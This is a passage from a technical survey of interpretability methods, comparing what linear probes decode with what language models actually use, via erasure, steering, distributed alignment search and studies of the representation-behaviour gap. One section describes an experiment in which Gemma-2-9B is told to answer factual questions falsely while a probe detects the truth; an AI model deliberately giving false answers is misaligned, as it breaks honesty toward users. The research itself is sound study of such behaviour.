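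$$(1,1) - \tfrac{6}{5}\,(2,1) = (-1.4,\,-0.2).$$

The output changes from 1 to −0.2, and the model now rejects the sentence. A researcher might conclude that the model uses grammaticality, but the output layer still ignores it. The swap changed the output because the direction included some of the second entry. A test of the fourth premise can therefore give a wrong result when the third premise is false.

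Another weakness of steering is that it can change the output even when the direction normally carries no information. If the output is $u^\top h$, steering changes it by $\alpha\,u^\top v$, which depends only on the steering strength and how the output responds to the direction. Templeton and colleagues raised the strength of the Golden Gate Bridge entry, which showed that the entry can affect Claude's text, but not how much the model relies on it when answering an ordinary question about San Francisco. Erasing and swapping give better evidence about normal operation, because erasing removes what the activation already carries and swapping uses values from real inputs.

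### Erasing linguistic properties from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. A single projection is rarely enough to erase a property with many possible values. They therefore trained a linear classifier for the property, removed every direction that it used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until a classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. If the rows of $W$ are one classifier's weights, each round replaces the activation with

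$$h' = h - W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W h,$$

after which $W h' = 0$ and that classifier has nothing left to read.

Removing any direction might harm the model, so they also removed the same number of random directions. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it was predicting and was right 94% of the time before any intervention:

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
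|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech clearly mattered to the model's predictions. Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but the predictions did not depend on them, and erasing them slightly raised the model's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property hurt the predictions. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the results for phrase boundaries show that a model can encode a property without using it at the point tested.

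The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence of use. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing the same number of random directions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model back the correct label for each erased property and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to between 93% and 97% for the other properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too.

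Later methods remove fewer dimensions. *LEACE* (2023) repeated the experiment on parts of speech and found that 20 rounds of the original procedure removed 360 dimensions but still left some part-of-speech information behind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares two replacements for that procedure. Mean projection removes one direction per class, so it would remove 12 directions instead of 264 for the broad parts of speech. LEACE has been proven to remove all linear information about the property.

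A lack of effect is also hard to interpret. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, as it does in training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The model may therefore use phrase boundaries a little in that setting. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that when researchers disable some attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens), later components partly compensate, by an amount that depends on the input. An erasure that has no effect is therefore good evidence only that the model did not need the property at that layer for that task.

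### Searching for the part to swap

A swap tests a more specific claim than an erasure does, because the claim includes which answer the model should give. But it is hard to know what to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a network that computes "and". The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, rotates the pair by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, and outputs "true" if those values add up to more than 1.8. The inputs $(0, 1)$ give hidden values of $(-0.34, 0.94)$, whose sum is too low. The inputs $(1, 1)$ give $(0.60, 1.28)$, whose sum is just high enough.

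To test the guess that the first hidden value carries the first input, we can copy that value from the run on $(1, 1)$ into the run on $(0, 1)$. If the guess is right, the network should then answer "true". But the hidden values become $(0.60, 0.94)$, which add up to only 1.54, so the network still answers "false" and the guess is wrong. If we first rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, each coordinate carries exactly one input. We can then replace the first coordinate for $(0, 1)$ with the one for $(1, 1)$ and rotate forward again. This gives the hidden values for $(1, 1)$, and the network answers "true".

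Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation from examples. For a rotation $R$ and a matrix $P$ that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the swap is

$$h_B' = R^\top\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_B + P\,R\,h_A\big].$$

With $k = 1$, this is the same as swapping along a single direction. The researcher supplies a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses, which determines what the network should answer after each swap. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make those answers more likely, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. Huang and colleagues used this method to find the order of the 100 tokens in their OLMo models.

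Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that determines whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. The best rotation reached 100% accuracy for the hypothesis that the network uses this algorithm, while the best match to groups of individual neurons reached 73%. Accuracy stayed near the chance level of 50% for a rival hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object. The method can therefore reject a hypothesis, at least in a network this small.

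Swaps can be highly accurate without showing what the swapped part represents. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, swaps were 100% accurate for a feature that seemed to record whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second search then split this feature almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. BERT used the information, but the evidence no longer supported a feature for the relation separate from the words' identities.

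An intermediate score can also hide which inputs an interpretation works on. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model to compute "(A and B) or C". Their search found an early layer that seemed to carry the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. When they sorted the inputs by whether swaps between them worked, the largest group consisted mostly of inputs for which "A and B" was false. The answer for those inputs is just C, so a feature that carried only C could be mistaken for the answer. They conclude that researchers should report where an interpretation works as well as how often.

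### The parts of a truth probe that affect the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe reads with what affects a model's answers. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. A probe on the model's activations detected whether a statement was true with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features, which they ranked in two ways.

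The first ranking was by alignment with the probe. If $w$ is the probe's direction, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its strength on a given input, the probe's score is roughly

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i),$$

and they ranked features by the size of $w^\top d_i$. The second ranking was by how sensitive the answer was to each feature,

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|,$$

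where $M$ is the model's preference for answering "True" over "False". Only 2 of the top 16 features were the same in both rankings, and 22 of the top 200. Chance would give about 0.02 and 2.4, so the overlap was far from random but still small.

They then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting $\sum_i f_i d_i$ from the activation, and counted how often the answer changed. They also measured how far the probe's own score moved. The row for the full direction comes from a companion experiment:

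| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| The full probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| Features chosen by alignment and strength together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

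The features most aligned with the probe moved its score more than three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. Using 54 features from both rankings raised the share of changed answers to 27%. Using all 126 tested features lowered it to 10%, because the lower-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

The title overstates these results. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model did use some of what the probe read. The problem was ranking features by alignment alone, which ignores how active they are. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues took strength into account, 16 features changed almost as many answers as the full direction. Sensitivity alone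 did no better than alignment, so it is a poor standard for what the model uses.

More than four fifths of the answers stayed the same without the direction. The model may have relied on other directions or layers, or removing the direction may have had too small an effect to reverse a confident answer. Almost all the answers that changed went from "True" to "False". In one test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed this way and 4 changed the other way, so removing the features took away evidence for "True" without making the model more honest. The experiment covers one layer of one model, and Tiwari and colleagues say they do not know whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

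### When a swap creates the effect

A swap can change the answer in the predicted way even along a direction that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and construct it in a network with three hidden values. The network copies its input $x$ to the output:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

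The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose we swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two. Swapping from an input of 5 into an input of 1 turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$. We would get the same output if the direction carried the input, but the swap worked by using the difference in the first value to change the second, which is always 0 in normal use.

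Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in real models, especially inside MLP layers. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and combines them into an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity don't affect anything later. The researchers gave the model sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right ending is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carried the order of the two names. They then measured how much a swap along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means that no preference remains.

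Makelov and colleagues found that swapping activations along one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, even though swapping the layer's entire activation did not reduce it at all. They then removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output. If the remaining part had encoded the order of the names, the effect should have survived, but it fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so that the model favoured the wrong name on average, and by 127.5% after the removal. They argue that swaps in the residual stream, where most probes read, are less prone to the illusion.

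Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check also rejects genuine directions. In the toy network, the third value carries the input. Its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, and the part of it that can affect the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. By their calculation, swapping 5 into 1 along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would classify this direction as an illusion too.

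The calculation depends on keeping the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap using a vector of length 1. After rescaling to that length, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes, but so does the illusory one. Because the network has a single output, the part of any direction that affects it is parallel to $(0, 2, 1)$, so every such swap gives the same result. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues also note that the roles of its directions are partly arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction the one that carries the input.

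The dispute about GPT-2 is easier to assess. Swapping the MLP direction made the model give the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues think this shows a failure to find any relevant structure, since the model normally gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this job, so a swap that removes about half of the model's preference for the right name is significant even if the answer rarely changes. On either account, the swap is poor evidence that the layer normally carries the order of the names. Swapping the whole layer as well is a simple way to catch such cases.

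### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations. If a network stores some features along curves, a rotation could miss them, so it seems reasonable to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, the test becomes empty. They replace the rotation with any reversible function $\phi$:

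$$h_B' = \phi^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,\phi(h_B) + P\,\phi(h_A)\big].$$

They prove that for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some $\phi$ makes every swap succeed. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs produce different activations, that at each layer every possible output can be reached from some activation, and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

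The idea behind the proof resembles the information-theoretic objection to probes. If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough $\phi$ can identify the two inputs in a swap, and its inverse can then turn the combination into an activation that leads to the required answer. $\phi$ and its inverse can therefore carry out the algorithm themselves, so the network only has to produce the output.

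The experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, flexible maps reached more than 80% accuracy in networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Flexible maps reached near-perfect accuracy in models of every size with random weights. The maps could also align the algorithm with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task.

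An obvious fix is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This makes the test much more informative. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps stayed low early in training and rose roughly as the model learned the task. But the restriction assumes that the model stores the relevant features linearly, which is often part of what researchers want to find out. It also doesn't fully solve the problem, because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

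Some evidence supports the assumption of linearity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a nonlinear representation of this kind of variable in a pretrained large language model, although there are examples in small recurrent networks. But most researchers had searched with linear maps, which would tend to miss nonlinear representations.

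Another useful restriction is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. A map that captures a feature the model uses for every name should pass this test, but one that only fits particular inputs will fail. As with probes, a claim about use depends on which maps the researcher allows, and it is more convincing when those maps are simple and work on unfamiliar inputs.

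Even strict tests do not always pick out a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every group of neurons. Several incompatible algorithms fitted the same network with 100% accuracy, and a single algorithm could fit in several different places. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the corresponding theoretical point that a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention even if this doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. Successful swaps are therefore stronger evidence that a model uses some information than they are for a detailed account of how it does so.

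### Tests across model sizes

The argument from model size needs evidence that larger models use more of what probes find in them. Most of the experiments described here can't provide it, because each involved interventions on only one language model, such as BERT, GPT-2 small or Gemma-2-9B. Huang and colleagues made swaps in a model that had learned the ordering task, but they compared model sizes with a regression rather than with swaps. The LessWrong post about switching off neurons in 23 models measured how many neurons the predictions depended on, but not which properties the models used.

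Sutter and colleagues compared model sizes, but their flexible maps succeeded even in models that could not do the task, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether models use what the maps find. Li and colleagues report that their method is helpful for models of different sizes, but that is a claim about the method. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across model sizes, even when different components carried it out. If that is common, a larger model may often use the same features as a smaller one, only more reliably.

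Comparing interventions across model sizes also requires controls. Erasing 20 directions removes 31% of the dimensions in a model of width 64 but only 0.5% in one of width 4,096, so the same procedure does more damage to unrelated information in the smaller model. Distributed alignment search has the opposite bias. When Geiger and colleagues tried it on networks with random weights, it failed in narrow ones but did increasingly well as the hidden layer became much wider than the input, because there was more random structure to search. A fair comparison would therefore repeat the intervention with random directions and on a copy of each model with random weights, and test it on inputs not used to find the direction.

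## When a represented feature does not show in behaviour

The argument's last premise is that larger models behave differently, and usually better, because they encode and use more of a feature. If this were generally true, a probe score would help predict what a model will do. But the information a probe can decode from a model's activations often differs from the information the model uses in its outputs, a difference called the representation-behaviour gap.

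A gap between what a probe finds and how a model behaves can arise in three ways. The model may encode information that does not affect its output. It may encode two features that fit its training data equally well, and generalise using the one its developers did not intend. Or it may perform a task well while the probe finds nothing, in which case the probe may be at fault.

### Geometric relations that models encode but do not name

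Engineering drawings provide a clear example of information that does not reach a model's output. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models text descriptions of computer-aided design sketches. The descriptions listed lines, circles and other elements with their measurements, but not how the elements were related. For a given pair of elements, the task was to choose one of eight labels, such as "parallel", "tangent" or "no constraint".

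A linear probe chose one of eight labels for each pair of elements, using the activations of the two elements. To get the model's own choice, the researchers had it complete a line such as "Constraint(E1,E2) =" and took the label with the most probable first token. They scored both on the same 2,000 held-out pairs using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the eight labels. Guessing gives 0.125.

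| Model | Probe | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.683 | 0.095 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.699 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.691 | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.709 | 0.257 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.725 | 0.344 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.714 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.716 | 0.141 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.716 | 0.129 |

Part of the difference comes from the models' preferences for particular labels. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" for 99.8% of the pairs. Liang and colleagues therefore ran a calibration check that corrects for labels a model favours regardless of the input. The models' scores rose to between 0.142 and 0.380, still 0.345 to 0.562 below the probes. Adding four solved examples to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's score only from 0.089 to 0.138.

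The comparison favours the probe, though, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled pairs what the dataset counts as "tangent" or "coincident", while the model had only the names of the labels. The answer can also be worked out from the text. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard type of classifier, scored about 0.70 from the measurements alone. Part of the gap could therefore exist because the probe was trained on the task and the model was not.

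Two further results suggest that the models contribute something. Probes of untrained copies scored 0.17 to 0.22 lower than probes of the trained models. When Liang and colleagues limited training to 400 labelled pairs, probes of three models still reached 0.611 to 0.627, while the trees reached at most 0.484. The activations therefore hold the geometry in a form much easier to learn from than the raw numbers.

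The researchers then fine-tuned the same three models on 400 pairs using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The scores for the models' own answers rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699, slightly above those of probes trained on the same number of pairs. The models may already have had the information and only needed to learn how to express it. LoRA can also change the activations, however, so they may have learned the relations during fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They also tried steering the models by pushing activations from the average for "no constraint" towards the average for "parallel", but this produced the answer "parallel" no more reliably than pushing in random directions.

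### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for the same kind of gap in factual knowledge. They needed a definition of knowledge that would apply to outputs and activations alike, so they based it on ranking. Take a question $q$, a set of correct answers $a$ and a set of plausible wrong answers $\tilde a$. For any method $S$ of scoring answers, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

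$$K_q(S) = \frac{\#\{(a,\tilde a) : S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\}}{\#\{(a,\tilde a)\}}.$$

The measure $K$ is close to an AUROC calculated within a single question. The model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Pairing each of two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. When the answers were ranked by how likely Gemma-2-9B was to generate them, the correct answer ranked higher in three pairs. When the model was asked whether each answer was true, and the answers were ranked by the probability of "True", the correct answer ranked higher in five. A linear probe trained to recognise correct answers ranked the correct answer higher in all eight.

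The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best output-based score for every model and every type of question. Its advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

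Ranking a set of answers to one question is a better test than classifying separate statements, because a probe can learn to recognise a wrong answer by detecting that the model is unsure, without any information about the right one. Still, ranking an answer first is easier than producing it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the true answer to the list for questions where the model had never produced it.

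The probe also had an advantage over the output-based scores, because the researchers trained it on about 2,000 other questions. Some of the knowledge it found may be visible in the outputs beyond the top answer. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that when a model gives a wrong answer or says it is unsure, the correct answer is often among its high-probability candidates.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* uses a two-answer example to show that information can reach a model's output scores too weakly to change its answer. Suppose the right answer is equally often 0 or 1. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of −1 when 1 is right and −2 when 1 is wrong, so it always answers 0. A probe of the model's activations could find the right answer every time the model errs, but the score for answer 1 also reveals the right answer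 every time. The probe's success therefore doesn't establish that the information failed to reach the output.

The same paper tested for this in Pythia-1.4B. The model was given several names paired with tasks and had to identify the task for one of the names. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, a decoder trained on the final activation did no better than one trained only on the output scores. The difference in loss was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. Each decoder had only 20 training examples per answer, so the test could have missed a moderate loss of information. The test does show that comparing a probe with a model's top answer cannot establish where the information disappears.

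### Representations that a model can report

Some of what a probe reads may lie in a part of the activation that has little influence on what the model says. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to separate this part from the rest. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

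$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

The researchers then found directions for concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations much as a mass-mean probe does. They split each direction into a part that a few of the lens's word directions could reproduce and a remainder. In one experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reportable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of a typical concept direction's variance. They tested both parts with swaps, in one task that asked the model to think of something and name it, and in another that required an unstated intermediate step:

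| What they swapped | Naming a chosen item (new item among top 5 outputs) | Two-step question (new answer ranked first) |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 88% | 60% |
| The reportable part of the concept direction | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

A two-step question might ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal representation changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the output. The remainder of the representation, outside the reportable part, also affected answers to such questions, but much of its effect came from later layers using it to rebuild the reportable part. When the researchers prevented this rebuilding, the success rate of swaps in the remainder fell from 28% to 6%.

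Whether a represented property affects behaviour also depends on the task. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish. To do this, the model must have used some representation of the passage's language other than the one the researchers had changed.

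In a similar experiment with line lengths, the model broke its lines at the right width, but the character count did not appear in the lens. When asked for the count, the model answered 46, and this time the number appeared in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

These results offer an explanation for why some represented features do not show in behaviour. A probe may read the large part of a representation that serves fluent writing, while answering a question about the same property depends on the small part. But the split is only approximate. The lens is designed to find directions that affect words, so their effect on naming partly follows from how they were chosen. The two-step questions are stronger evidence because the swapped word never appears. In *A review of Anthropic's global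 workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, an outside researcher finds those interventions convincing but expects the lens to miss some concepts and detect others that are absent. A concept that takes several tokens to write may have no direction in the lens, so the rest of the representation may also contain some reportable information.

### Two features that fit the same training data

In these examples, a model fails to express something that a question asks for. A model can also express the wrong feature because its training never distinguished that feature from the intended one. Suppose that an image classifier has to separate waterbirds from land birds, and that its last layer receives two features. One, $f_1$, is 1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a land bird's. The other, $f_2$, is 1 for water in the background and −1 for land. The output is

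$$o = 0.5 f_1 + 2 f_2,$$

and the classifier answers "waterbird" if $o$ is positive. If every training image shows a bird in its usual surroundings, the output is 2.5 or −2.5 and the classifier is always right. A probe for the bird's shape is also always right. But for a waterbird on land the output is −1.5, so the classifier calls it a land bird. The probe score was accurate and the model even used the feature, but the background outweighed it.

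In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues found that image classifiers that relied on backgrounds had often still learned the features of the object itself. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the answer, made the networks rely on the background much less. Since the earlier layers did not change, they must already have contained the object features.

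In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt and colleagues studied when language models use the features they represent. They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on examples that two rules explained equally well. One rule was linguistic, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contained "the". They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules disagreed. Models learned to represent the linguistic features after relatively little pretraining, but needed far more text before they relied on those features over the superficial ones. Versions pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words mostly followed the superficial rules. The standard version, pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed the linguistic rules more often, though not consistently.

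Both studies are old and their models are tiny by current standards, so they do not show which features a current model would rely on. Warstadt and colleagues studied the amount of training text, not model size. But the same design would work on a current model. It requires training examples that two features explain equally well and test examples on which those features give different answers. A probe score for the intended feature cannot replace this test, because the score can be equally high whichever feature the model relies on.

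### Competent behaviour and a failed probe

Conversely, a model can do a task correctly even though a probe finds nothing. Li and Kim's grammar probes, for example, missed distinctions that small models made in their predictions. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports a more extreme case from a study of whether a language model represents the options it rejects.

The task was a maze written as text. Two first moves, A and B, led along separate routes to different rewards, and the model had to name the better move. Google's Gemma-4-31B chose correctly in all 60 short mazes and 48 of 60 longer ones. Sion then trained a probe on the activation just before the answer to pick, from six labels, the state two steps along the route that the model had *not* chosen.

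The mazes came in pairs that differed along this route, and the probe scored only if it was right on both. Guessing would succeed in about 2.8% of pairs. The probe succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a classifier that used only some features of the text and the model's choice. Sion had fixed the method and the criterion for success before looking at the test data, so the hypothesis clearly failed as stated.

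Later checks showed that the probe could not have succeeded. It compared the activation with a fixed embedding of each label, and the labels were arbitrary names. The same kind of probe could not identify states that the prompt stated explicitly. However, simple linear probes could decode the move the model was about to choose with 97 to 100% accuracy, so the activations did contain decodable information.

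Sion next replaced the fixed embeddings with the model's activations at the points where it had read each label. The new probe identified the unchosen state with up to 82% accuracy, but this result was no easier to interpret, because only two states lay two steps from the start, one on each route. A probe that recognised the chosen state could therefore identify the other by elimination. A control that used elimination was right in both mazes 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the direct probe.

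A third design removed the shortcut. Two states on the rejected route swapped roles between the mazes in each pair, so that the one that had continued to a reward now led to a dead end, and vice versa. The model's choice and the activations for both labels stayed the same. This time the probe passed its checks. It identified a state on the chosen route from twelve labels with 88.6% accuracy, and it also predicted how that route continued. For the rejected route, its accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing (p = 0.18). Accuracy rose to 70.3% when the rules that differed came earlier in the prompt, so that the label activations could also differ.

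The last design was exploratory, and Sion does not conclude that the model lacks a representation of the rejected route. The information might be at another position or in a form the probe could not read. The model might also not need it, because it could find the best reward and trace the route backwards without working out every step of the alternative. The checks on the chosen route rule out only the simplest explanation, that the probe could not read such labels at all. Without those checks, the first result would have looked like evidence that a competent model represents almost nothing about its options.

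### Whether the gap narrows with size

On the geometric relations, the models' outputs did not improve in step with their probe scores, as they would if larger models encoded more and expressed it equally well. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the probe's score rose only from 0.683 to 0.709. The model's own score stayed below 0.10 up to 3 billion parameters and then reached 0.257 at 7 billion, so the gap was about 0.6 in the three smaller models and 0.45 in the largest. The gap varied more between model families than between sizes of Qwen2.5. In the three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.45 in the largest Qwen2.5 model.

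The Pythia models show a similar separation on the task of matching names to tasks, where probe accuracy had jumped at 1 billion parameters and then stayed about level. At the end of training, the model with 6.9 billion parameters was no better at the task (0.321 accuracy) than the one with 1.4 billion (0.323). Choosing one of the six tasks in the prompt at random would give 0.167. The models' accuracy depends heavily on the details of the test. A second implementation gave 0.610 for the smaller model, and another run gave 0.417 for the larger one.

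Training changed the gap between probe accuracy and the model's own accuracy more clearly than size did. In the second implementation, probe accuracy on the 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.261 early in training to 0.972 at the end, while the model's own accuracy reached only 0.610. The gap grew by about 0.18 with each tenfold increase in training. But the information was easier to use late in training. The researchers steered the activation towards the probe's answer whenever the probe and the model disagreed. This lowered overall accuracy slightly after 8,000 training steps, from 0.255 to 0.238, but raised it from 0.323 to 0.753 at the end of training.

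Later stages of training can make a model's outputs more or less accurate. When the Allen Institute trained OLMo-2-7B on examples of good responses, wrong answers fell from 194 to 58 out of 400, and probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. In a related 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on code reduced accuracy on the matching task from 0.590 to 0.510, while a probe refitted at each step showed no detectable trend. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* notes that the lack of a trend does not prove that the encoded information stayed constant.

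Acharya and colleagues made the most careful comparison across model sizes, in a study of letters and words. They found that only the information at the answer position grew reliably with size. About 70% of the signal at a word's own tokens was already in the token embeddings. The growth at the answer position came entirely from the later half of the network and depended mostly on the question. For a word's last letter, about 70% of the effect appeared only when the prompt asked for that letter. Asking a different question about the word's spelling accounted for 8%.

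It would be natural to expect this growing signal to close the gap, and at first it seems to. For the last letter, the difference between the probe's accuracy and the model's own fell from 0.424 in the smallest models to 0.013 in the largest. But by then the probe was 99 to 100% accurate and had no room to improve, so the gap would have narrowed whenever the model's answers got better. Acharya and colleagues therefore also measured it on a logit scale, which replaces each accuracy $p$ with

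$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On the logit scale, the distance from 0.50 to 0.90 is about 2.2, and so is the distance from 0.92 to 0.99. A gap in accuracy can therefore shrink from 40 points to 7 while staying about the same in logits. The correlation between model size and the last-letter gap was −0.81 in plain accuracy but only −0.31 on the logit scale, which is not significant with 16 models.

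On the other tasks, the gap narrowed with model size for word length, widened for naming the letter before a given one, and stayed near zero for picking out a letter by its position. None of these trends was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The probes also had hundreds of labelled examples and the models only three, so part of a small model's gap may come from difficulty with the answer format.

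The results differ for facts, partly because researchers can use a model's outputs to measure both whether it has encoded a fact and whether it can recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original article up to that point, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might recall where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club.

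GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts by this definition, but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without first writing out their reasoning. Larger models encoded more facts but were not necessarily better at recalling those they encoded. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly.

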